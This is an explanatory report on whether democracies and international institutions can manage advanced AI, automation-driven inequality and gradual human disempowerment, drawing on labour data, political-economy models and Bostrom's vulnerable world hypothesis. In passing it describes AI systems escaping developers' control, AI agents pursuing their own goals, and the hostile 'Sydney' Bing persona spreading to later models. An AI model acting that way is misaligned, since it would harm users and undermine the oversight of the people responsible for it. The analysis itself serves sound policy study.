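# Whether Liberal and Global Institutions Can Govern Advanced AI and Automation-Driven Inequality

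## What liberal and global institutions are, and what advanced AI may change

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to require human judgement, such as writing, programming, translation or research. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable systems. Governments and international organisations are trying to limit the dangers of these systems, tax the profits and prepare for job losses, using institutions much older than the technology. Parliaments, courts and tax offices took their present shape when states needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and when new machines usually spread slowly enough for the law to keep up. Economists, philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether such institutions can manage advanced AI over the long run and share out its gains. Some would keep and repair them,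 some want a much stronger world authority, and some would give up on liberal government altogether.

### Liberalism and the globalist framework

This report uses "liberal" in the broad sense common in political theory, not the American sense of left-wing. A liberal country has a market economy, an elected government that operates under law, and individual rights. Sweden is liberal in this sense, and so is the United States under either party.

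Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a legal scholar, divide this arrangement into markets and democratic government in *Liberalism Forever*, their defense of liberal institutions even for the far future. They count both elections and structural devices such as the separation of powers as part of democratic government. Rights of property, contract, speech and voting determine the details of how markets and government operate.

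Markets are useful mainly because prices combine what millions of people know about what they want and what goods cost to make. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so people could not write it down for a planner, but they reveal it when they choose among goods at different prices. Markets also fail, as when a monopolist produces too little and charges too much, or a polluter harms people who had no part in the deal. In a liberal system, the government corrects such failures by breaking up monopolies such as Standard Oil, making polluters pay, or taxing the rich and giving money to the poor.

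Goldstein and Salib use selectorate theory, a model of how leaders stay in power, to give one reason a government might protect people from dangerous AI. A dictator who depends on a few hundred generals and officials can buy their loyalty with private favours. A leader who needs the support of half the electorate cannot afford that many favours, so it is cheaper to provide public goods, such as roads or schools, that benefit everyone. Protection against dangerous AI is also a public good, so on this theory elected leaders have some reason to provide it.

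The dangers and profits of AI cross borders, but no leader needs the votes of people in other countries, so institutions between states have to cover that gap. The globalist framework is governance through universal bodies, treaties and shared rules for trade and capital. The main universal body, open to every state, is the United Nations (UN). Its General Assembly gives each member one vote but can mostly only make recommendations. Treaties are binding, but only on the states that join them. The rules for trade and capital keep markets open across borders, so a company can train an AI model in one country, book the profit in a second and sell to customers in a hundred more. Enforcement is the framework's weak point. For example, the appeals body of the World Trade Organization stopped hearing cases in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

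"Globalist" is also an insult for people suspected of serving a rootless elite against their own nation, and it often carries an antisemitic undertone. This report uses the word descriptively because no other common word covers UN bodies, treaties and open capital markets together. Many who use it as an insult are also objecting to real institutions, which their defenders ought to be able to name. A country can take part in the globalist framework without being liberal, as China does by belonging to the UN and the World Trade Organization, and a liberal democracy can leave treaties and raise tariffs.

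### AGI, labour share and capital share

The larger forecasts about jobs and power concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people. The definition covers only work, so a system could meet it without being conscious or otherwise resembling a person. Earlier machines took over some tasks and made people more valuable at others, but AGI would by definition leave few tasks that people could do better.

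Economists measure the effect on incomes with the labour share and the capital share, the parts of national income paid as wages and as returns to owners. Suppose a firm adds $10 million of value a year and employs 100 people at $60,000 each. Wages come to $6 million and the firm's owners receive $4 million, so the labour share is 60 percent and the capital share 40 percent. The firm then replaces half its staff with AI systems. If output stays the same, wages fall to $3 million and the labour share falls to 30 percent, while the other $7 million goes to the owners and to whoever financed the systems.

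If the machines then raise output to $15 million and the firm gives its remaining 50 workers a 20 percent raise, the labour share falls again, to 24 percent. This share can therefore fall while wages rise for those who keep their jobs. How the other 50 workers fare depends on whether they find work elsewhere, what it pays, and whether they own any of the capital. Most people own little capital, so a shift from wages to capital usually widens inequality.

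### Two problems that feed each other

Advanced AI raises two problems that people often treat as one. The first is catastrophic or irreversible harm. This could come from an AI system that its developers cannot control, a weapon built with AI's help, or lock-in, in which one set of values or rulers can no longer be displaced. The second is the distribution of income and power, meaning who gets the money when machines do the work and who can still influence government. Gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces human participation, would start as a problem of distribution and could end in lock-in.

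An institution can be good at managing distribution and bad at preventing catastrophe, or the reverse. Democracies are good at correcting errors because, as Goldstein and Salib point out, voters do not have to know the best policy in advance; they only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. That works fairly well for distribution, since a bad tax law does its damage over years and the next parliament can repeal it. It works badly for catastrophe because some errors leave nobody in a position to correct them. Goldstein and Salib argue that the ability to correct errors becomes more valuable as lock-in becomes easier. This seems right for rulers who entrench themselves step by step, where an election can still interrupt the process, but that ability helps much less against a single catastrophic event.

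Inequality could make catastrophe more likely. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe a feedback loop in which high inequality gives elites more influence and the public more grievances, which weakens democracy and makes it less able to limit inequality. They think a sudden displacement of workers by AI could speed up this loop. Their paper is about inequality, but the argument also applies to safety. If a few companies earn most of the profit from AI, they can spend it on lobbying against rules that would slow them down, and a government that depends on taxes from those companies has its own reasons to regulate them lightly.

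Fear of catastrophe could also concentrate power, because people can use it to justify secrecy, emergency powers and allowing only a few trusted organisations to build the most capable systems. A remedy for one problem can therefore worsen the other. Strict licensing of developers may keep dangerous systems away from careless people while protecting incumbents' profits, and letting everyone download the models spreads both power and danger.

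### Where things stood in December 2026

AI systems have improved quickly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports that they solved 4.4 percent of the problems on SWE-Bench, a widely used test of software engineering, in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. By late 2026 the strongest models could pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. They often completed programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. The methods for making them act as their developers intended remained unreliable.

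The labour market had changed much less. US unemployment was low in November 2026, at 4.0 percent. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs, where analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that the unemployment rate fell only because some 178,000 people left the labour force. Hourly wages had risen 3 percent over the year, while prices rose 3.7 percent. Rainey quotes one economist who called the report "awesomely strong" and another who called it "shockingly weak", though neither reading depends on AI.

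Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country with roughly 160 million payroll jobs. The count is a poor measure because it leaves out vacancies that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave, while including layoffs for which companies found AI a convenient explanation. Using a separate model, Goldman estimated a net drag of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June 2026, roughly double the rate of announced cuts. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. Meanwhile, construction employment tied to data centres, the buildings that house AI hardware, was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, although that work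 ends when the buildings are finished.

Only a quarter of US workplaces used AI, so small totals are not very surprising. If AI is displacing people, the effect should appear first among people firms have not yet hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for it in the records of ADP, the largest US payroll company. In the November 2025 version of their paper, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI replaces labour instead of assisting it. By August 2026 the gap had reached 19 percent, though the same research still found no widespread displacement (Smith 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*).

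Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such signal in a government household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees, even when the count included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Both results can be true, because a graduate who fails to find programming work and takes a job in a shop drops out of the exposed occupations in the payroll data without being counted as unemployed in the survey. Moves like this would hurt graduates without causing mass unemployment.

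The fall in the US labour share is weaker evidence of AI's effects than it first appears, because most of it came before anyone could buy a modern AI system. The official series divides what firms in the nonfarm business sector pay for labour by the value of what they produce. According to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), the share was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. In the second quarter of 2026 it reached 52.8 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent productivity gains behind record profits largely to older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. Daco also thinks the share could fall below 50 percent. Workers'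 position was therefore weakening before modern AI, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, among others, counts the failure to share prosperity as a cause of liberal democracy's present troubles.

Large inequality driven by AI automation is so far mainly a forecast. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That deadline has not passed, and the figures for young workers are consistent with the start of such a change. Goldstein and Salib offer the standard reason for doubt, which is that Marx saw real pressures on wages in early industrial economies and wrongly predicted that they would lead to a crisis. He was wrong because markets created new kinds of work and elected governments built the welfare state. It is uncertain how far the comparison holds for AGI, since the factories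 of Marx's time still needed workers.

### Four questions for any institution

Governments must therefore choose between acting on thin evidence and waiting for better evidence that may arrive too late. Anyone judging a law, treaty, tax or plan for AI can ask four questions about it.

1. Does it act in time? The jump on SWE-Bench took about a year, which is less than many legislatures need to pass one major law.
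2. Does it reach those who build and own the systems? A treaty does little if the countries where the developers work stay outside it, and a tax does little if the profits can move elsewhere.
3. Does it bind them when that is costly? A company may sincerely promise to share its future profits, or to pause if its models become dangerous, at a time when the promise costs nothing. This is a commitment problem: others do not believe a promise because the promiser will later have no reason to keep it. Courts, penalties and votes are ways of supplying the reason.
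4. Can the governed correct it? People subject to the institution need some way to change its rules or remove its leaders when it goes wrong. An authority with enough speed, reach and force to satisfy the other three tests may be hard to correct for exactly that reason.

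## Whether democracy survives when human labour is no longer needed

Citizens usually correct their institutions through elections, but they also have bargaining power because governments need them to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. If AI took over most of that work, citizens would keep their votes but lose this other source of power. Some AI researchers fear that votes would then have little influence. Defenders of liberal institutions think elections can be effective without that bargaining power.

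### How citizens could become unnecessary

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the pessimistic argument, which applies even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

They start by observing that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want. This is partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The larger reason, they think, is that none of these systems can run without human labour and thought. This dependence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

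A state depends on its citizens for money, force and administration. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, puts taxes on employment at just over 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain, so both governments gain when their people are healthy, educated and productive. Police and soldiers come from the population, and they can refuse to fire on it or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers built schools and widened political rights largely because they needed taxpayers and soldiers.

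AI could weaken all of these ties. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, surveillance software and autonomous weapons could replace police and soldiers, and AI systems could draft laws and decide cases. This could happen without anyone intending it, as ministries automate to save money on clerks and armies automate to keep up with their rivals.

The economy serves people for a similar reason. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a customer's coffee because they earn money from it, and she can pay for it because she earns money from her own work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output. If wages disappeared, companies would produce for whoever held the money instead. In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably, perhaps better than now, but control a shrinking share of resources, while most economic activity goes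 into projects such as building more computers for AI. In the more severe one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and ordinary people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

Culture is the least obvious of the three. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep a harmful one going for longer. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, and later models were trained on these texts. Users could then coax Sydney-like behaviour out of other companies' models with a few lines of text. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models reproduced it so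 easily.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to check another moves the problem somewhere else. If the state taxed AI companies and supported people who lost their jobs, those people would depend on the government instead of an employer, and the government would no longer depend on them. Meanwhile, the companies' growing profits would buy them influence over both culture and politics.

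This argument describes a chain of incentives, without dates or probabilities, and some of its links may be weak. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long plateau would give legislatures time to adapt. Recent history also suggests caution, because the US labour share has drifted down for decades and nobody has lost the vote as a result. Either political power depends only loosely on wages, or the connection matters only when the labour share gets close to zero.

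### From capital to the intelligence curse

Rudolf Laine reached a similar conclusion by thinking about what money can buy. Today a rich investor often has to find talented people, judge their talent correctly and persuade them to work on his project instead of their own, which gives talented people without money a way to get ahead. If an AI system could do the same work, the investor could copy a good one and run as many copies as he could afford. He could then buy results directly. Laine worries less about poverty than about stasis, in which the people who are rich when this happens stay on top because nobody else can work their way past them.

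That argument became a chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), which applies the same reasoning to governments and companies. Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can remove their rulers by voting or revolting. AI that replaces labour takes away the first reason. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. Oil can run out, which gives an oil state some reason to educate its people for other work, and the state still needs people to run its wells and its army. Neither limit would apply to AI combined with good robots.

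Drago and Laine also suggest that one sign of the curse would be a government relying on taxes from AI companies and their business customers roughly as much as oil states rely on oil. Oil brings in about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, taxes on all companies made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in 2022. The test is useful because anyone can check it from published accounts.

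They expect competition between states to make matters worse. They draw on work by McInnes and colleagues on ancient metallurgy. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favoured a small elite in chariots. Iron could arm a large part of the population, and as mass infantry took over, power spread and inequality fell. A technology that wins wars without mass participation could concentrate power and raise inequality, and a state that spent heavily on its citizens might lose to one that spent the money on machines.

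### Why elites granted the vote

These arguments leave open how much a vote is worth when nothing else backs it up. The best-known economic model of democratisation, from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), explains why people with power would share it. Britain's elite extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although it could expect poorer voters to tax it. Taxes did rise, from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927, and income inequality fell sharply between 1871 and 1901. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elite gave way mainly because it feared revolution.

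Paying the poor not to revolt would have been cheaper than giving them the vote, but the rich had a commitment problem because they could not credibly promise to keep paying. Suppose each poor person gets 20 a year without transfers from the rich and 50 with them. A successful revolt gives each of them 35 a year, which is less than 50 because fighting destroys part of the economy. The rich lose everything in a revolt, so they would pay almost any amount to avoid one. However, the poor can organise a revolt only in some years, such as during a slump or after a lost war. The rich pay transfers in those years and stop in the others, and everyone knows this in advance.

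Let q be the share of years in which revolt is possible. The poor get 50 in those years and 20 in the rest, an average of 20 + 30q. They compare this with the 35 they would get by revolting now.

| q | Worth of the promise | Worth of revolt | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 35 | 35 | The promise is just good enough, and the elite keeps power |
| 0.2 | 26 | 35 | The promise fails, so the elite grants the vote, worth 50 every year |
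| 0 | 20 | No opportunity | The elite pays nothing and grants nothing |

The original model also discounts the future, so a transfer today counts for more than one expected later. If people value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, the promise at q = 0.2 is worth 28.4 instead of 26, which is still too little.

Surprisingly, when q = 0.5, well-organised poor people get money but no vote, because they can threaten the elite often enough to make its promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. The poor get the vote when they can threaten the elite only rarely. In *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, Acemoglu (2026) calls the ability to revolt de facto power, which comes and goes, and the vote de jure power, which lasts longer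 because it rests on formal institutions. By granting the vote, the elite turns the temporary power of the poor into lasting power, which makes its promise credible.

The history fits reasonably well. According to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, revolutions in France and parts of Germany in 1848 preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Fear of revolution was probably not the only cause. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also played a part, especially in votes for women. These other causes matter for the age of AI because a party that extends the vote to win new supporters can gain from doing so even if nobody can revolt.

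### What happens when revolt becomes impossible

Automated policing pushes q towards zero. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, explains that dictators normally cannot tell sincere supporters from people who are pretending. Digital surveillance helps them find the real opponents and arrest those few, which costs less and provokes less anger than repressing everyone. China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017, the year it began trials of software that identifies individual voices on telephone calls. Robotic police would make repression easier still, because they would not refuse an order to shoot. Such technology could also lower the gain from a revolt from 35 to below 20, and then nobody would revolt, whatever the value of q.

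As q falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the elite's promises become less credible, and people without the vote find it easier to win. Once q reaches zero, they have no way to win it. People in autocracies therefore have the most to gain from political rights shortly before the technology matures. Their rulers can see this too, and have good reason to buy surveillance systems early.

The model is more comforting for people who already have the vote, but only because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take voting rights back. They defend this in a footnote, arguing that excluding people becomes harder once political parties exist, while admitting that coups happen. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) drops the assumption. Democracy redistributes income, which gives the rich a reason to overthrow it, and the reason is stronger in more unequal societies. In the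 invented example, if there are nine poor people for each rich one, paying the extra 30 to all of them costs the rich person 270 a year for as long as democracy lasts. AI could raise that cost by widening inequality. It could also make a coup easier, because the plotters would need the cooperation of fewer soldiers.

Elections might still survive. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Bidner, Francois and Trebbi, 2015) tries to explain why elites in many countries respect election results but do not allow a free press or the rule of law. It argues that elections let rival members of the elite share power credibly, since today's loser can win next time. The 2016 revision shows that this can work even if citizens cannot rebel and the government redistributes nothing. The right to vote could therefore outlast the threat of rebellion that produced it, but lose most of its value. In the example,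 the poor would still vote but receive something closer to 20 than to 50.

### The liberal reply

In reply to the pessimists, Goldstein and Salib first doubt that human labour must become worthless. Suppose a computer running an AI system can earn $100 an hour on drug research or do bookkeeping, and there are too few such computers for all the research worth doing. A firm would then pay a human bookkeeper up to $100 an hour to keep the computer free for research, even if the computer keeps better books. Because of this comparative advantage, better AI raises human wages under these conditions. If computers become so plentiful that the best remaining use of one earns $1 an hour, the bookkeeper's wage falls towards $1. Wages also suffer if AI runs short of something people also need to live, such as energy or land. Dorrell reports similar results from a model by the economists Anton Korinek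 and Donghyun Suh, in which wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough but collapse if machines take over every task. Nobody knows yet which case will apply, so this argument shows only that a collapse in wages is uncertain.

The political part of Goldstein and Salib's argument does not depend on wages. They expect mass job loss to create widespread demand for redistribution, because most voters would be out of work and would not want to starve. Governments would tax AI and give people money. Those people would remain the economy's main customers, so companies would keep making what people want even if machines did all the work.

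Selectorate theory explains why a leader would agree to this. It holds that leaders who need many supporters can win them more cheaply with public goods than with private favours. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the members whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A monarch may need the support of just over half of a small nobility. A dictator may draw on a large population but need only a few key supporters, who stay loyal for little reward because so many others could replace them.

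Suppose a leader has $10 billion a year to spend in a country with 10 million adults. A dictator who needs 1,000 supporters can give each of them $10 million. An elected leader who needs 5 million votes can give each supporter only $2,000. If the same $10 billion would pay for hospitals and clean water worth $3,000 to every adult, the elected leader would do better to build them, while the dictator would still do better to hand out cash. This calculation is the same whether the money comes from wages, oil or AI, which is the strongest point in the liberal reply. An elected leader has to answer to the people who can vote her out as well as to those who fund the government, but Kulveit and colleagues write as though only the funders matter.

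Selectorate theory takes the size of the winning coalition as given. It predicts what leaders do when they need 5 million votes, but the pessimists fear that leaders will stop needing them. The reply therefore partly assumes that elections will survive, which is what the pessimists doubt. Goldstein and Salib consider the case where the risk of revolution falls to zero. They answer that new technology may also give ordinary people powerful weapons, and that AI agents with their own goals might demand transfers too. Neither point does much to answer the pessimists. A weapon that lets a few people kill many does not give the poor a better life after a revolt, and it gives the state an excuse for more surveillance. AI agents would presumably bargain with the government for themselves rather than for people.

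Still, the reply narrows the disagreement, because established democracies start with real elections and a pessimist has to explain how those elections would stop being real. A coup could do it quickly, and money could do it more slowly. Boix reports that the richest 0.01 percent of US households gave between 10 and 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 percent in 2012. In the 1980s they gave about as much as trade unions, and by 2012 they gave four times as much. Candidates can increasingly suit their donors even while ballots stay secret and votes are counted honestly.

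### Oil states and Norway

Kulveit and colleagues rely on the example of rentier states, which live mainly on income from abroad, such as oil sales, and depend little on taxing their citizens. Goldstein and Salib object that this misreads Hazem Beblawi, one of the economists who developed the idea. Beblawi required that the income come from outside the country and that only a small part of the population be involved in producing it. He wrote that an internal rent, "even substantial, is not sufficient". In a typical Gulf monarchy, the state owns the oil, sells it to foreigners and needs few of its own citizens to do so. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers can strike today.

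They are right about Beblawi, but the distinction may not carry over to AI. The source of income matters politically because domestic production has normally involved many citizens, but a domestic data centre can employ very few people. An AI economy could therefore fail Beblawi's first condition, that income comes from abroad, while meeting his second, that few people help produce it. The second seems to matter more for citizens' leverage. Some of the income would also be external, since AI companies sell worldwide.

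Actual oil states differ widely. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each kept the same autocrat for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. That matches the case of q = 0.5, in which people get transfers without a vote. Gulf welfare could therefore shrink if surveillance removed the threat, so Drago and Laine do not count such welfare states as an escape from the curse.

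Norway is the liberals' best example. Its sovereign wealth fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its government remains responsive to voters. Goldstein and Salib attribute this responsiveness to the government's need for both democratic consent and private companies' help in extracting the oil. It also mattered that Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press, long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries which were already fairly democratic did not. So a democracy can stay democratic after a huge windfall if its institutions are good before the money arrives.

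Norway shows that voters can keep control of a resource, which is encouraging for today's established democracies. But the Norwegian state still needs its citizens as workers and taxpayers. Around 70 percent of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and most adults work. No country has yet tested whether voters can keep that control when the state does not need them.

### Who owns the machines

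Goldstein and Salib reasonably object that the pessimists say little about who would own the AI. They list four possibilities, and the strength of their reply to the pessimists depends on which one holds.

If the government owns a single dominant AGI, it doesn't need anyone's taxes, much like a Gulf monarchy with oil wealth. Owners then can't restrain the government by withholding payment, and only elections can. A country that already had strong courts and a free press might remain democratic, as Norway has with its oil wealth, but one without them would have little chance of developing them later.

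If a handful of companies own similar AI systems and compete fiercely, customers benefit from low prices, but the government depends on a few large taxpayers. Goldstein and Salib think concentrated ownership need not matter, even with a single owner, because a majority can easily vote to expropriate or heavily regulate a company with few votes. They note that liberal countries have long taxed the highest earners at high rates. Boix gives a reason to doubt that this would be easy. The rich tolerate democracy more readily when they can move their assets out of a government's reach, and digital know-how moves easily. If AI companies can leave, their owners have little reason to attack elections, but voters cannot get much money out of them. If they cannot leave, voters can take a great deal, which gives the owners a strong motive to capture or overthrow the government. Data centres are hard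 to move but software is not, so both dangers could exist at once.

If many cheap models can do most valuable work, ordinary people could own the AI that earns their living. This is the most favourable case for liberal government, since the state would again need taxes from millions of citizens who could withhold them. People would have to own the computers and the power supply as well as the software. Goldstein and Salib argue that redistribution itself would spread ownership, because people who receive money can buy shares in AI. This is plausible, but voters would have to win the transfers before ownership became so concentrated that the owners could block them, which is one reason some reformers want to give citizens capital directly.

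In the strangest case, billions of AI agents own themselves and sell their labour to buy energy and computing power. The state would then depend on the agents for revenue, and like the nineteenth-century poor, they would be productive but have no vote. Giving each agent a vote would be dangerous, because anyone with enough computers could create voters. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping the agents' total share of the vote or limiting how fast they can reproduce, and writing such rules into constitutions. Under the commitment model, however, a disenfranchised group that can stop the economy at any time has the power to change those rules, and humans would be the elite deciding what to concede.

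### Rich countries, poor countries and people who do not work

Rich democracies have tended to survive. Boix counts 69 collapses of democracy into dictatorship between 1800 and 2007. Half happened in countries with an income per person below $2,500 a year, another third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none above $10,000. One explanation is that an extra dollar matters less to people who are already wealthy, so they mind taxes less and have less reason to support a coup. Wealth has also removed most of the extreme poverty that used to cause riots and revolutions. Elections also help, because politicians who fear losing them respond to new hardships before these become dangerous. Boix calls this re-equilibration and expects it to preserve rich democracies as AI spreads, provided the shock is not too sudden or large.

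But all of these rich democracies needed their workers. In the twentieth century, employers supported public schools and health care partly because they wanted healthy, trained staff, so business and voters often wanted the same spending. Boix expects that alliance to weaken if AI companies hire only a small part of the labour force. Companies would resist paying for schools they do not need, while voters without good jobs would ask for cash. The figures on past stability are therefore weaker evidence about an economy without workers than they appear.

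Better evidence comes from how rich states already treat people who do no paid work. The United States has fewer than half as many payroll jobs as people, and most of those without one are children, pensioners, carers, or people who are ill or disabled. Retired people cannot strike and no army needs them, yet politicians in most rich democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. This counts against the idea that governments look after only those who produce something, and it is what selectorate theory predicts, since pensioners vote in large numbers. But pensioners also have allies in workers, who pay for pensions partly because they expect to draw one and would otherwise have to support their own parents. If nearly everyone lived on transfers, recipients would have far more votes than pensioners do now, but they would no longer have a working majority on their side that could strike.

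The problem is harder for poorer countries. Many have grown by offering cheap labour to foreign manufacturers, but Boix points out that a robotic factory gains nothing from being near cheap workers. Companies may move production back to be close to their richer customers. Middle-income countries could then lose their export industries, and the poorest might never build any. Their governments would have less money to help people who lose work, and many do not face elections that would press them to try. Even where elections work well, voters can influence only their own government. A garment worker in Bangladesh whose factory closes cannot vote in the countries where large AI companies pay tax, and her own government has no such company to tax.

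## Whether dangerous technology requires a stronger world authority

A pathogen or an AI system that escapes control in one country can harm people in every other country, so even a government that regulates both well is exposed to other governments' failures. Some writers therefore ask whether the world needs an authority strong enough to control dangerous technology everywhere. Others think such an authority would be more dangerous than most of the technologies it controlled.

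### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and a technology cannot be uninvented once it is drawn.

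His main example is the nuclear bomb. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. But the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have known that bombs would be hard to make. If anyone could have made one from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, Szilard could not have warned his colleagues without spreading the secret, and others would have discovered it anyway. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, and still lost many cities to extortionists, fanatics and people who wanted to see what would happen.

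Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

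- States cannot watch people closely enough to make a seriously illegal act almost impossible.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's urn model is crude because it treats every invention as a blind draw. Researchers often know roughly what they are looking for, and the harm a technology does depends partly on the defences around it. Bostrom accepts that people can sometimes guess in advance how harmful a technology will be, and he recommends slowing dangerous research while speeding up protective research. This delays the danger but does not solve the problem if attack stays easier than defence.

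### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom calls the easy bomb a type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. One in a million of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000 attackers, and a police force that stopped 99 percent of them would still miss 80. The danger also depends on the size of each attack. Five people who need a year to build one small bomb might not endanger civilisation, but they would if they could make a virus that kills billions in that time.

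In a type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating. During the Cold War, missile submarines were hard to find, so either superpower could retaliate after a surprise attack and neither gained much by striking first. If the submarines had been easy to track, each side might have attacked for fear of being attacked. Bostrom sees a similar danger in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

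A type-2b vulnerability arises when millions of people each do a little damage, as with climate change. If greenhouse gases warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3, ordinary driving and heating could devastate civilisation without anyone intending it. Appeals to conscience would probably not be enough. Bostrom suspects that half the world's population would do something slightly harmful to save less than 1 percent of their income.

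Type 0 is an accident that careful people fail to foresee. American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954 to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had calculated that the blast would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

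### What safety would require

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He dismisses the first, a halt to all technological development, as unrealistic and ruinous. The second is to change people's motives, which works badly against weapons that are easy to make. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a given weapon. It could be one or several thousand, and Bostrom treats each tenfold range as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 then helps only if the weapon requires between 4,000 and 8,000 of them, which is about 8 percent of the range on this logarithmic scale. Bostrom himself estimates that halving the number would cut the risk by 5 to 10 percent.

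That leaves preventive policing and global governance. To illustrate the first, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software watches the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. This surveillance would do little about dangerous acts by states, so a world authority would also have to ban those acts and inspect every country. The authority would have to overrule any state that refused to watch its citizens, even if that state's constitution protected their privacy.

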